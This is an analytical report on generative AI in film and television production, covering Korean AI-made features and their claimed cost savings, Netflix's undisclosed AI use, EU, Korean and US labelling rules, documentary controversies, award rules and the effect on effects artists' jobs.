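CJ ENM has published more about *The House*, a 60-minute horror film that it released on its streaming service in May 2026. Actors performed on an indoor green-screen stage, and Google's models generated every background and effect. The shoot took four days. UPI reports that the film cost about $337,000, and the lead producer, Jeong Chang-ik, said this was at most a fifth of what a comparable conventional film would cost. He also said that a scene of someone defeating a monster now costs about as much to make as a scene of the same person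 drinking coffee.

UPI's reporter found the film fairly forgettable, with visible flaws. Jeong's comparison is also a little generous, because a director using conventional methods with $337,000 would write a film with fewer monsters.

### The 40% saving on *The Gulf of Aden*

Kang Yun-sung, the Korean director on Lee's panel, gave a smaller figure for *The Gulf of Aden*, a larger kind of film about military operations at sea. The A.V. Club quotes him as saying that "it came to a reduction of around 40 percent" when his team calculated the savings for financing.

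The figure is therefore an estimate made to raise money, and it compares the planned film with a hypothetical conventional version. ANMTV's *Netflix revela uso de inteligência artificial em cerca de 300 títulos*, the fullest account of the panel, adds that the production's test video was made entirely with AI.

Kang said that only part of the saving came from replacing computer graphics and effects. The makers had also simplified the shoot, which made the production somewhat shorter. He didn't say how much of the 40% came from the shoot, but it was probably a large part. Even on an effects-heavy production, halving the cost of effects would save only about 15% of the budget, leaving 25 percentage points to come from elsewhere. Simplifying a shoot at sea could plausibly save that much, because every day on the water means paying for boats, safety crews and a full film crew that may be waiting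 for the weather. A production that generates the ships can do more of the filming on a stage.

InterPositive's patent provides a rough check on Kang's figure. Park reports that the patent puts the saving on filming at "conservatively from 10-20% of total production costs", through fewer background actors, second units, reshoots and distant locations. Adding the top of that range to a 15% saving on effects gives 35%, a bit below Kang's figure, but the patent gives no method for its numbers either.

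Other Korean estimates vary widely:

| Production | Claimed saving | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| *The Gulf of Aden* | About 40% | Estimate for financing |
| *The House* | At least 80% | Producer's comparison with a similar conventional film |
| *Expedition Villa* | About 30% | Korea Copyright Commission |

BizHankook's *AI films without 'actors, sets, or cameras' show commercial potential* reports that the makers of *Expedition Villa*, a horror film from late 2024, cut total production costs by about 30% by automating 20–30% of post-production. This can't be right as stated, because automating 30% of post-production would save at most 30% of the post-production budget, which is only part of the total. Either the tools also saved money during filming, or someone confused a share of post-production with a share of the total.

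### *Run to the West*

Kang was much less willing to give a number a year before the Busan panel, when he was promoting *Run to the West*. He said in TenAsia's *Director Kang Yoon-sung Unveils Korea's First AI-Driven Feature Film 'Jungang-gye'* that it was hard to quantify how much AI had saved, and gave one example, a car explosion that would normally take four or five days.

The film began when the telecoms company KT proposed a short AI film while Kang was shooting a series. He had a short script called *Mobius* and decided to expand it. In March 2025, he said, the technology wasn't good enough to blend with live action, but it improved while they were shooting, and the finished version used the newest tools. Kwon Han-seul, who had won a prize for the AI short *One More Pumpkin*, co-directed.

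*Run to the West* is a live-action fantasy. Its makers used AI mainly to composite images and create creatures, in place of conventional computer graphics. It opened in Korean cinemas on 15 October 2025 and runs only 60 minutes, according to The Korea Herald's *South Korea debuts first AI feature film 'Run to the West'* (2025). The Korea Times' *‘Run to the West’ puts AI at the center* (2025) called it the first Korean feature to use AI throughout its production.

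The A.V. Club says the film "bombed hard" with audiences and critics, who disliked the visuals among other things. The article gives no admissions or revenue figures, so it is unclear how badly the film did, and a very short film released into a shrinking market might have struggled anyway. Its reception is still a poor sign for the method, especially as Kang's earlier film *The Outlaws* was a hit.

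In Edaily's *강윤성 감독 "AI 기술? 천지차이로 달라져…올해 기점 될 것"* (2026), Kang says that the technology he used for *Run to the West* can't be compared with what he had for *The Gulf of Aden*, and predicts that many more films and dramas will use AI starting in 2026. He is probably right that the tools have changed, but that doesn't mean audiences will like the new film better.

### Films made almost wholly by generation

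*Run to the West* and *The House* are AI-assisted films, because a camera recorded the performances. In a wholly generated film, a model makes nearly every image on screen, including the people. The three examples Netflix named in July also appear to be AI-assisted.

*Man in Hanbok*, a 67-minute fantasy in which a 15th-century Korean inventor meets Leonardo da Vinci, is entirely AI-generated. It won the top prize at a Korean AI film festival and opened in Korean cinemas on 21 May 2026. The Korean Film Council's article *Korean AI Films Make Their Mark on the Global Festival Circuit* praises the story but says that getting AI films from festivals to cinemas and streaming services is still a challenge. The article lists prizes and a distribution deal but no ticket sales.

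*Stellar*, a 90-minute science fiction film about a robot that comes to see humans as a threat, was due in cinemas in October. A reporter who saw it in September thought the robot battles were as tense as those in ordinary films, but noticed stiff movement, poor picture quality on a large screen and lips about half a second out of sync with the voices. This account comes from Money Today's *Made a 90-minute film for less than 10 thousand won* (2026), a machine translation whose headline garbles the budget.

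The film's makers spent more than 500 million won on AI fees alone. That is roughly the total cost of *The House*, so generating everything isn't necessarily cheaper than filming some actors for four days. Much of the money went on clips that weren't used. The makers generated tens of thousands of clips and edited from 13,000 of them. The 13,000 were probably a shortlist, because they would average about 0.4 seconds each if all of them were in the film.

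More features made entirely with AI were due in Korean cinemas in November, according to CNN Indonesia's *Korea Selatan Bersiap Rilis Lebih Banyak Film AI di Bioskop* (2026). AI films are plentiful. The Busan International AI Film Festival received 2,365 entries for its December event and is showing 22 films, 정 (2026) reports in *부산국제AI영화제 3일 개막…세계 AI 영화 22편 한자리에*. But admission is free, so a full house wouldn't show that people will pay to see them.

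None of these features has been reported as a box office success. By contrast, *The Ugly*, which *Train to Busan* director Yeon Sang-ho made in 2025 for around 200 million won, sold more than a million tickets and took roughly 11 billion won, according to Resonate's *Korean Filmmakers Including ‘Train To Busan’ Director Turn to AI* (2025). UPI describes it as a microbudget production, a separate response to the same shortage of money. It is the best example so far of a very cheap film finding an audience in Korea, but its success did not come from generated pictures.

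Established directors have had more interesting results with shorts. In November, the Seoul Independent Film Festival showed seven shorts that each paired a film director with an "AI director". In *[특집] 캐릭터는 시댄스 2.5, 대사는 클링, 음향효과는 일레븐랩스로!*, 이 (2026) asked the AI directors how they had worked. Their answers show that making a film with no filmed footage still takes a lot of filming and design.

The model used for *The Old Man and the Piano*, an animation with cloth characters, couldn't read sheet music and kept getting the fingers wrong. The team hired two pianists, filmed them from several angles and used the footage to guide the model, which then matched the real performance about 90% of the time. For the action film *Girl with a Blade: Happy Day*, the makers built a ruined Seoul district in 3D software to keep the background the same from shot to shot, and used real actors' faces, voices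 and movements. An AI director on a third short, about a family looking for a new planet, said a single shot could take all day.

Chen (2026) reports in *AI opens new creative possibilities for filmmakers* that *Girl with a Blade* took about four months to make. Its director, Park Sin-woo, estimated that a live-action version could have cost 5 to 10 billion won ($3.8 million to $7.5 million). Nobody would spend that on a short film, so this is another case where the tools made the work possible but saved no money.

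### Whether the objections come mainly from Hollywood

According to The A.V. Club, Lee and Kang both claimed in Busan that mainly Hollywood makes a fuss about AI. Park instead attributes the contrast to The Hollywood Reporter's own observation that Hollywood's creative community remains deeply wary, while Asia's content industry mostly sees an opportunity. The A.V. Club was working from The Hollywood Reporter's report, so it may have presented a journalist's observation as a claim by the speakers.

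The comparison between Hollywood's "creative community" and Asia's "content industry" is lopsided because the first consists of writers, actors and artists, while the second includes the companies that employ them. Hollywood's companies also see an opportunity in AI, as Netflix's purchase of InterPositive shows. A fair test would compare Asian writers, actors and directors with American ones.

Park Sin-woo, who likes the tools and plans to keep using them, told Chen that Korean directors were still divided, and more hesitant about generating a whole production than about using AI to cut costs or replace some effects. Lee Ha-young, a committee member of the Directors Guild of Korea, told BizHankook that AI could remove constraints on filmmakers, but that the industry had to balance this against the interests of the people already working in it. Because AI could replace even screenwriting,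 he wanted at least a basic agreement on identifying films made with it. Lee was speaking for himself in about mid-2025, not stating guild policy, but his comments resemble what an American guild official might say.

When asked about AI at the festival three days before Lee's panel, the Chinese actor Fan Bingbing said it wouldn't replace actors. She also complained that the characters in AI-made short dramas look so alike that she has trouble remembering their faces (박, 2026, *3년 만에 부산영화제 찾은 판빙빙 "AI, 배우 대체할 수 없어"*).

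Some objections in Asia have been much stronger. In India in 2025, the actor Dhanush and the director Aanand L. Rai publicly condemned a re-release of their film *Raanjhanaa* that used AI to give it a happy ending. In Japan, a trade body representing publishers and animation studios demanded that OpenAI stop training Sora on its members' work. Both disputes were more about consent than about the technology, as are many of the American ones.

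The evidence on audiences is mixed. *Agent Kim Reactivated*, a drama on the Korean network SBS, included a sequence of about three minutes made entirely with AI and told viewers so in a caption. The series passed a household rating of 21.6% within four episodes, according to Gim (2026) in *So Ji-sub, aka “Director Kim,” Performed a 3-Minute Action Scene Using AI*. Korean viewers evidently didn't abandon the series over the sequence, but they may have tolerated it, enjoyed it or been watching for the star, So Ji-sub. *Run to the West* used far more AI and failed, though bad reviews are enough to explain that.

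The claim is partly right about companies and largely wrong about the people who make films. Korean producers seem keener than American ones to talk about AI in public. The collapse in Korean film finance explains this more simply than a difference between East and West, since a director who can't get a film funded has less to lose from trying the tools. AI was also a major issue in Hollywood's 2023 strikes, which made objections there better organised and much better known.

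### "We still need humans"

The speakers in Busan were also more cautious than the claim about Hollywood suggests. Shackleton (2026), a journalist who covers Asian film, attended Netflix's panel and one hosted by Kling AI, a video generator company. In *BUSAN 2026*, she says she was struck by how the message had changed since last year, and she gives the new message in the heading "We Still Need Humans".

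ANMTV's account of the Netflix panel supports her. Kang said AI pictures had improved but conveying emotion to an audience was still difficult, and automating creative steps could mean fewer people and less of the collaboration that films depend on. Lee agreed that human involvement was essential. Kimball Thurston of Wētā FX described some AI tools as aids that leave the artist's intention unchanged, and said the technology still had trouble reproducing colours accurately. Lee also said *Glory* had used generative tools for scenes with large crowds, so the "enhanced crowds" in Netflix's July letter could have come from *Glory* as well as *Brasil 70*.

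At Kling's panel, the director Kim Sung-soo said he used to think AI would kill cinema but had changed his mind, according to Фильм Про's *Как создатель корейского хита «12.12»*, a Russian summary of a Variety report. He gave up on an eight-minute short because no model could show a giant insect crashing into a crowded train carriage, and went back to it a few months later when one could. He made the film with a team of nine.

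Kim is preparing a seven-part series with a 15-minute motorway chase. He plans to generate the whole chase first, then decide which shots need real actors and which need conventional effects. This reverses the usual order, in which a production films what it can and uses effects to fill the gaps.

The Korean company MooAm hires only AI artists who have directed at least one live-action short. Its head of production said on the same panel that when the person running the model has never made a film, the faces, sets and lighting all come out looking the same. This practical reason for employing people with film experience is more convincing than general praise for human storytelling.

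The new message also suits the companies that hosted the panels. Kling sells its software to filmmakers and Netflix commissions work from them, so neither would gain by telling filmmakers they were no longer needed. A company can also sincerely believe that films need people while employing fewer of them, since even a small team like Kim's, with nine people, fits that belief.

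## What viewers are told

Netflix hasn't published a list of the roughly 300 titles, and subscribers usually can't tell from the service whether a particular title used generative AI. In July it named three titles in a letter to shareholders, which few subscribers read. TechRadar's *Netflix has admitted to using AI on '300 movies and shows'* (2026) describes the letter as "obtained" by the gaming site Kotaku, which suggests a leak, but Netflix publishes these letters.

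### Looking up one title

Netflix has disclosed that *The American Experiment* contains 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage. That is 4.5% of the series, based on the episode lengths on its public Netflix web page, which add up to 380 minutes. On 20 October, three months after the disclosure, the page listed the series' age rating, its six genres and whether members could download it, but had no notice about AI.

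Viewers learn little more from the publicity. Netflix's *Oh Say Can You Stream* (2026) promotes the series through its subject, its interviewees and its executive producers, who include Tom Hanks. The director didn't mention generative AI in the interview Netflix published with him.

The episodes don't seem to identify the footage either. POV Magazine's critic wrote that Netflix was introducing viewers to the technology "without clearly stating it from the offset", which suggests there is no notice at the start. The end credits might include one, but the critic doesn't mention one, and many viewers stop watching before the credits finish.

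Credits are a poor guide to the use of generative AI. They list effects companies and artists, but a company such as Eyeline does both generative and conventional work, so its name doesn't show which kind a production used. The 2023 short film *Dog and Boy* was an exception. It credited its background design to "AI (+Human)" but didn't name the person who had worked with the software.

Netflix uses the term AI with subscribers when promoting a feature. In November it began testing AI Discover, which recommends what to watch. Slashdot's *Netflix Launches First AI-Branded Content Recommendations Feature on TVs* (2026) calls this the company's first consumer-facing feature explicitly branded as AI-powered, so Netflix apparently had no AI label for titles before then.

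### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act is the law most likely to make Netflix tell viewers more. Under Article 50, providers, which make AI tools, must put a machine-readable mark in whatever their tools generate. Deployers, which use the tools professionally, must tell people when they are seeing a deep fake, a term the Act defines broadly.

These duties began on 2 August 2026. Providers whose tools were already on sale had until 2 December to add the marks, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) reports that the regulation amending the Act took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline.

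According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, material generated before 2 August needs no label, although the Commission encourages deployers to add one. This exempts the AI-enhanced footage in *The American Experiment*, which came out in June. It almost certainly exempts *Glory* and *Brasil 70* too, since Netflix described their sequences as finished in July. The law will therefore first affect titles made this autumn.

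In guidelines published on 20 July, the European Commission (2026) interprets "existing" to include places that could plausibly exist, so an invented stadium can be a deep fake but a dragon can't. Content can be a deep fake even if its maker didn't intend to deceive anyone.

The guidelines are the best available indication of how the Act applies to films and series. They aren't binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

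A generated shot of a packed stand in a drama series like *Brasil 70* resembles a real place and event, but is probably not a deep fake. The Commission considers generated background scenes and special effects in ordinary film production unlikely to mislead, because audiences expect them. One of its examples is a film in which real actors perform in front of AI-generated historical buildings.

But the Commission treats "fully AI-generated actors" differently from generated crowds. A generated spectator who bursts into tears in close-up when Brazil scores is doing an actor's job. The guidelines don't specify when a member of the crowd becomes an actor, so productions will probably have to judge by how much the audience notices the person.

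A realistic AI-generated battle from the American Revolution in a documentary is probably a deep fake. The Commission mentions inauthentic or untruthful representations of people, places and events in documentaries. Its test of authenticity includes how the images were made and whether real people took part, so viewers who mistake generated soldiers for costumed reenactors have been misled, even if they know no camera filmed the Revolution. The Commission also tells deployers to consider children and others who are easier to mislead.

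A generated sketch of a living room set may look completely real, but it needs no label because the designer and director know where it came from and viewers never see it. If the designer hangs the picture on the wall of the set, viewers do see it, but as decoration in a fictional home, so it probably still isn't a deep fake.

A fourth case, an actor made to look younger, shows how the lighter duty for artistic works applies:

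| Use | Probably a deep fake? | Likely duty to viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Distant crowd in a drama | No | None |
| Battle in a historical documentary | Yes | A standard label |
| Sketch for a set | No | None |
| Younger face in a comedy | Yes | A notice that doesn't spoil the film |

The lighter duty covers deep fakes in works that are "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. The deployer still has to disclose them, but may do so in a way that doesn't interfere with the work. The Commission gives the example of a film on a streaming platform that uses de-aged actors or digital replicas of dead ones. It is much stricter about documentaries, because a deep fake that is both informative and creative must carry the standard label.

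Reality television is harder to classify. TechRadar reports that a new Netflix reality show used an AI-generated voice of the late actor Gene Wilder, and one of the site's editors thought this went "too far". A replica of a dead actor's voice is likely to be a deep fake if viewers could take it for a real recording. The lighter duty for creative programmes might apply to the show, but only if viewers can easily tell that it is a creative programme.

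### Who has to add the label, and when

The Commission's guidelines make it difficult for Netflix to argue that the production company is the deployer because its artists used the tool. Under the guidelines, a company that commissions an advertisement isn't a deployer if it has no control over whether and how the agency uses AI. Netflix does have control, because it requires written approval for generated material in finished episodes. An effects firm's work can also count as the deployer's own if the firm uses the tool on the deployer's behalf and under its control.

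Netflix isn't the deployer of a licensed film, which another company made and Netflix only distributes. The film's makers still have to disclose its deep fakes if they expect it to reach viewers in the EU, even if they work in Los Angeles. The Commission encourages distributors to keep these labels but doesn't require them to under the Act.

Viewers must get the notice before or when the deep fake appears. A line in the end credits therefore seems too late, though the guidelines allow some flexibility for artistic works. A notice deep in a menu or in the terms of use doesn't count. If viewers are likely to miss the beginning, the deployer should repeat the notice later where possible. This matters for a series because some viewers don't start with the first episode.

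The European Commission has also published a voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Its signatories agree to put labels where people will notice them under normal conditions, according to Munch (2026) in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The code offers an optional EU icon in three versions. Netflix could easily fit the icon on screen, because it already shows the age rating and the reasons for it in a corner when a title starts.

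Netflix may be a provider as well. The Commission treats a company that develops a generative system and uses it in-house as both provider and deployer, which could describe Netflix's use of InterPositive. Much of InterPositive's work, such as colour correction, should fall under an exception for standard editing, but replacing a missing shot goes well beyond standard editing. The Commission doesn't require marks on material used only during production, but this exemption doesn't cover the final output.

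Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Netflix had revenue of about $45 billion in 2025, so 3% would be about $1.35 billion. Regulators would be very unlikely to impose the maximum over an unlabelled battle scene, but the possibility gives Netflix's lawyers a reason to ask productions about deep fakes.

### South Korea and the United States

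South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 31 requires AI businesses to tell users when sound, images or video that are hard to distinguish from reality were generated by AI. For artistic or creative work, they can do this in a way that doesn't interfere with enjoying it, as in the EU. The maximum fine is 30 million won, around $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

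The Korean law's labelling duty falls on companies that supply AI products and services, which limits what it does for film audiences. The science ministry's guidance treats a film company that uses someone else's tool as a user of AI, and users have no duty to label their work. SBS therefore probably did more than the Act required when it captioned the AI sequence in *Agent Kim Reactivated*. It is less clear how the duty applies to a company that builds its own tools, as Netflix does.

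No US federal law requires an AI label on a Netflix series, and the best-known state laws don't cover series. Since June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose synthetic performers in their ads. These are computer-made characters that look human but aren't recognisable as any real performer. The fine is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. An ad for a film or series is exempt if the ad uses the performer in the same way as the work itself, so a trailer for a series with a synthetic detective would not need a disclosure.

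California's AI Transparency Act requires the makers of large generative systems to put hidden marks in their output and offer a free detection tool. It exempts services that provide only professionally made television, films, streaming or games. Other California laws protect performers, and the heirs of dead performers, by requiring consent for digital replicas, but viewers may never learn that anyone consented.

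### *What Jennifer Did*

Viewers of most dramas know that the events are invented or performed by actors. A documentary presents its people and events as real, and viewers may treat a photograph in it as evidence. Netflix had a dispute over this before it announced any generative effects to shareholders.

*What Jennifer Did*, released in April 2024, is about Jennifer Pan, whom a Canadian court convicted over a 2010 attack on her parents. In one scene, a school friend describes her as "bubbly, happy, confident" while three photos of her in a red dress appear on screen. 404 Media's *Netflix Doc 'What Jennifer Did' Uses AI Images* describes the photos as contrasting sharply with the quiet, shaken woman in most of the film.

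The technology site Futurism noticed distorted hands and teeth in the photos and reported that the images appeared to be AI-generated or altered. Jeremy Grimaldi, an executive producer, told the Toronto Star that the photos were real and that the filmmakers had changed only the background, to protect the person who supplied them. His explanation is hard to reconcile with the pictures, because changing a background wouldn't normally distort hands or teeth, but a tool may have altered more than the filmmakers intended.

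Even if Grimaldi was right, a short caption could have told viewers that the background was altered. The photos supported a claim about what Pan was like, and her murder conviction was still under appeal. That makes them a more serious problem than a generated ship in *The American Experiment*, which shows a type of ship and isn't evidence about a living person.

*Roadrunner*, a documentary about the chef Anthony Bourdain, had drawn similar complaints in 2021. The director used AI to recreate Bourdain's voice for a few lines that Bourdain had written but never recorded, and audiences learned about it from an interview. POV Magazine describes a "massive" uproar over both films, notes that *The American Experiment* and *Brasil 70* have drawn less criticism, and suggests that people are getting used to the technology. The kind of image probably matters too, since neither example from Netflix's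 letter is known to attribute invented words to a real person or alter a photograph used as evidence.

### What documentary makers recommend

The Archival Producers Alliance, a group of people who find and license historical material for documentaries, was drafting guidelines on generative AI when the dispute over *What Jennifer Did* began. Its founders worried that undisclosed AI images would create a false historical record. For example, a viewer might post a still from a documentary online, and a later filmmaker might find it and use it as an original photograph.

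The group published its guidelines in September 2024. It asks filmmakers to look for real primary sources first, and to tell audiences when they use generated material that could pass for real. A filmmaker can do this with a caption, a distinctive visual style or a notice in the credits. It also recommends keeping an internal record of each generated image, including the prompt and the software. The guidelines are voluntary, so a production that ignores them faces criticism at most.

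A caption on a generated scene keeps the film's audience from being misled, but it may be lost if someone cuts a clip from the scene. A distinctive style, such as a coloured border around every generated image, is more likely to remain in the clip. However, it would make a battle sequence less absorbing, and producers presumably pay for such sequences because they are absorbing.

Protecting someone can also justify changing an image. *Welcome to Chechnya*, a 2020 film about gay people fleeing persecution, used machine learning to replace their faces with those of activists in the US. The filmmakers told viewers about the disguises. The film's testimony would have been much less credible if viewers had found out later.

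The newest dispute at Netflix is about *14th*, Ava DuVernay's documentary on the US constitutional amendment that made citizenship a birthright. It was due on the service on 4 December. The filmmakers used AI to animate historical photographs of Black Americans. Token Runner's *Animating the Archive* (2026) quotes a reviewer who says the people in them "blink, laugh, and fidget".

DuVernay says the team didn't fabricate a person or make anyone say something they hadn't said. In The A.V. Club's *Ava DuVernay invites you to make up your own mind about AI*, she defends the technique by saying it has brought people "closer to that time in history". Token Runner says her defence relies on the archival producers' guidelines, which exclude retouching, restoration and increases in resolution.

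That defence is weak if it means that animating a photo is restoration. Removing a scratch recovers something the camera recorded, but no camera recorded these people laughing, so the laugh is a guess. In The A.V. Club's *AI documentaries won't let the dead rest*, Monica Castillo argues that DuVernay could have staged the moments with actors or left the photographs alone. She also says the film is condescending to its audience because it is made as if every picture has to move.

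Under the EU's rules, the animated photos would probably count as deep fakes in an informative work and need a standard label, unless the team finished them before 2 August. That exemption applies even though the film came out in the autumn. Viewers can't tell whether a particular photo was animated before or after that date.

### For and against labels

The main argument for labels is that they let people choose. Some viewers object to models trained on artists' work without permission, or to the loss of jobs. They may want to avoid a series made with generative AI even if every shot looks perfect. At present they can do so only by avoiding Netflix altogether, as some critics have urged. In October, The A.V. Club complained that the technology was getting into what people watch without their knowledge.

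Labels could also protect trust in titles that don't use generative AI. Viewers who learn about a few undisclosed cases may start to suspect every impressive shot, which is unfair to an artist who spent a month painting one by hand. Some filmmakers have responded by labelling their own work. The 2024 horror film *Heretic* stated in its credits that its makers had used no generative AI, and in 2025 the Apple TV series *Pluribus* carried the line "This show was made by humans".

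A good credit could help artists who use generative AI. If a compositor directed a model, rejected 40 versions and repaired the last one, the credit "AI-generated crowd" would attribute the compositor's work to the software. The credit could instead name the compositor and add "using generative AI".

The most practical objection to labelling is that Netflix's definition of a GenAI workflow sets no minimum level of use. If Netflix releases 600 originals a year, labelling all 300 titles would put the label on half its new originals, including some with no AI-generated material on screen. Viewers would soon ignore the label, as they ignore cookie notices, and it would not help them identify a documentary that had fabricated its archive material.

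Conventional effects also carry no label. A false fleet built by an artist in 3D software is no more authentic than a generated one, so it seems odd to warn viewers about only one of them. This objection is strong for films in general, where labels are mostly about how artists work and what the software learned from. In documentaries, a better answer is to label both fleets as reconstructions. The EU has used this approach elsewhere. Its Digital Services Act lists prominent markings for false but realistic content as a possible measure for very large platforms, whatever technology made the content.

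Labels may also mislead people about unlabelled scenes. If only AI-generated battles carry a notice, some viewers will assume that an unlabelled battle is accurate.

### Three kinds of label

The simplest design is a yes-or-no label, such as "Made with generative AI", on the title's page. It is cheap because Netflix already asks productions to report any intended use. But it treats very different uses in the same way:

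| Use | Yes-or-no label | Label by type of use |
|---|---|---|
| A set sketch that nobody sees | Made with generative AI | No label |
| A stadium crowd | Made with generative AI | Generated backgrounds or crowds |
| A younger face | Made with generative AI | AI-altered performance |
| A battle in a documentary | Made with generative AI | AI-generated reconstruction |

Viewers would learn much more from a label that gave the type of use. It would also take more work, because someone would have to update the record whenever an editor cut or replaced a shot. Productions might disagree about the categories, especially for a shot that is partly filmed and partly generated. But Netflix already asks about finished images, performers and real events when it decides whether to approve a use, so it should have most of the information.

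YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* shows that a large service can require disclosure without including minor uses. YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic content that viewers could mistake for a real person, place or event. It exempts clearly unrealistic content, special effects and generative AI used for production assistance. These exemptions, read literally, would probably cover Netflix's stadium crowd and set sketch. Whether they covered the documentary battle would depend on whether YouTube counted it as a special effect, so Netflix would need a separate rule for documentaries.

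The third option is provenance metadata, data attached to a file that records how someone made or edited it. The best-known standard, C2PA, uses a digital signature and a mathematical fingerprint of the file. If someone changes a pixel without updating the record, the fingerprint no longer matches.

In the hypothetical stadium shot, the video generator would sign the clip of the crowd. The compositing software would then add an entry for the combined shot and keep a link to the original clip. If the next program didn't support the standard, the link to the earlier entries would be lost. Netflix compresses each finished episode into many versions for different screens, so it would have to sign each version again. The television app would also have to show the information to viewers.

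Metadata is therefore a poor label by itself, and the EU doesn't let deployers rely on machine-readable marks to tell viewers about a deep fake. It would be more useful internally, where Netflix could compare the files with what its contractors reported and catch some uses they left out. The best arrangement would probably combine this check with a label by type of use, limited to altered performances and realistic scenes in documentaries. Viewers who want to avoid generative AI completely would need a fuller list of uses on the title's page.

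### Whether viewers want labels

In June 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. Of those surveyed, 76% thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or people had made pictures, videos and text, but 53% had little or no confidence that they could.

In October 2025, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries about AI music for the streaming service Deezer. About 80% wanted clear labels on music made entirely by AI, while 45% of music streaming users wanted to be able to filter it out. Many people evidently want to know when music is made by AI, even if they would still listen to it. The figures would probably be lower for a drama with one AI-generated crowd, since the survey asked about songs with no human performance.

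Surveys like these make labels seem to have no drawbacks, and few people will tell an interviewer that they want less information. Experiments can show how a label affects people's judgement.

In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed social media posts with different labels to 7,579 Americans in two experiments. Every label they tested made people less likely to believe the claim in the post. Labels that stated only that AI had made the content had little effect on whether people said they would engage with it. If labels also reduce belief in documentaries, an AI label on a battle scene might make viewers doubt the narrator's account of who won, even if historians had checked it. A more specific label, such as "AI-generated reconstruction based on written accounts", might prevent some of that doubt, but the experiments didn't test it.

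Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found a similar effect in 13 experiments about people at work. Participants had less trust in people who admitted using AI, including teachers who used it for grading and designers who used it for clients. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the use. This helps explain why Netflix might prefer not to disclose AI use in a particular title, and why staying silent is risky, since an effects artist or a viewer who pauses on a frame may reveal it later.

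Deciding whether to trust a teacher is very different from watching a series. A better test would show the same episode to two groups, tell only one about the generated shots, and measure whether each group enjoyed it, believed it and kept watching. Netflix routinely tests different versions of its service on its members, so it could run such a study more easily than almost anyone else.

### Oscars and Emmys

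In April 2025, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, announced that generative AI would "neither help nor harm" a film's chances. It told voters to consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative authorship. After a dispute over AI-adjusted Hungarian pronunciation in *The Brutalist*, some members had wanted films to have to disclose their use of AI, but the Academy didn't adopt this requirement.

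The Academy's rules for the 2027 ceremony are stricter about actors and writers. A performance must be "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent", and a screenplay must have a human author. The Academy can ask filmmakers for more information about their use of AI. An AI-generated stadium crowd wouldn't disqualify the lead actor or the film, and a de-aged performance could qualify if a person clearly gave it.

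The Television Academy, which runs the Emmys, reserved the right in its 2026 rules to ask about AI but did not impose a general ban. Neither organisation requires producers to tell the public what they told the judges. *The American Experiment* came out after 31 May, the cutoff for the 2026 Emmys, so voters could first consider it in 2027.

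## What happens to creative work

If generative AI halves the time an effects shot takes, the work available to artists won't necessarily fall by half, because productions may order more shots when each one is cheaper.

### Fewer hours per shot, more shots

Suppose the producers of a series order 1,000 effects shots that take 20 hours each, or 20,000 hours in all. New tools cut the time to 10 hours a shot, so the producers order 1,500 shots instead. The artists now work 15,000 hours, 25% fewer than before. If a full-time artist works 1,800 hours a year, the series needs about eight artists for a year instead of eleven, even though it has 50% more effects shots.

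The order would have to double to 2,000 shots to bring the total back to 20,000 hours. In general, if the tools save a share *s* of the hours on each shot, the number of shots has to rise by a fraction *s*/(1 − *s*) to keep the total hours the same.

| Hours saved on each shot | Rise in shots needed to keep total hours the same |
|---|---|
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 75% | 300% |
| 90% | 900% |

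The last row of the table matches the speed Sarandos claimed for the collapsing building in *The Eternaut*, if "10 times faster" referred to hours of work. Few productions want ten times as many shots of that kind. *The Limits of Disruption* quotes Christopher Nichols of the software company Chaos, who expects "fewer artists per project but more projects in general". The table shows how many more projects would be needed to offset the smaller teams.

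Correcting AI output can take as much time as the AI saves. Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026), a study of California's creative industries, calls the time spent supervising and correcting AI an "automation tax". The owner of a VFX company described a high-profile television production where 15 artists had to fix the AI's output, which eliminated the savings. In the example above, five hours of repairs per shot would bring the total for 1,500 shots to 22,500 hours, more than the original order. But a producer who lost money this way would probably drop the tool or wait for a better one, so artists can't rely on getting the extra hours.

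Producers also tend to start from a budget rather than a number of shots. If the series has $2 million for effects and pays $100 an hour, it can buy 20,000 hours of work. If $200,000 of that now goes on software, the series can buy 18,000 hours, however fast the artists work. Artists therefore keep most of their hours as long as productions keep spending the same amount on effects. Sarandos said the savings would probably go into more content. That would create jobs, but many of them would be for actors, drivers and carpenters, and compositors can't easily move into that work.

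### Work that appears or moves

Artists gain work when a production makes a scene it would otherwise have cut. If a sea battle has 200 shots and each takes 10 hours, effects artists get 2,000 hours of work they wouldn't have had. Netflix says generative AI has saved key shots in some of its productions, and in those cases it may have added to employment.

Sometimes the new work replaces someone else's. The savings on filming predicted in InterPositive's patent would mean fewer days of work for extras and camera crews, while effects artists might gain some. According to Park, the patent also proposed that the software's vendor charge a fraction of the savings as its fee, which would have moved money from wages to a software company. The three-minute AI sequence in the Korean drama *Agent Kim Reactivated* needed no shoot, so nobody had to light a set or perform a stunt. Morpheus Studio, which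 made the sequence, generated more than 2,000 shots, from which someone had to choose the 289 it kept.

Work can also move between companies while the total stays the same. If Netflix gives Eyeline 5,000 hours of work that an outside firm would have done, Eyeline hires and the other firm lays people off, possibly in another country. Park reports that Netflix didn't answer when asked whether Korean and Indian effects houses would get InterPositive's tools. If they don't get them, they will have to bid against companies that Netflix owns and equips with faster tools.

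### Writers and directors

The main American film unions, which represent writers, actors and directors, first negotiated terms on generative AI in 2023, when the writers and actors went on strike. All three renewed their contracts in 2026 without a strike.

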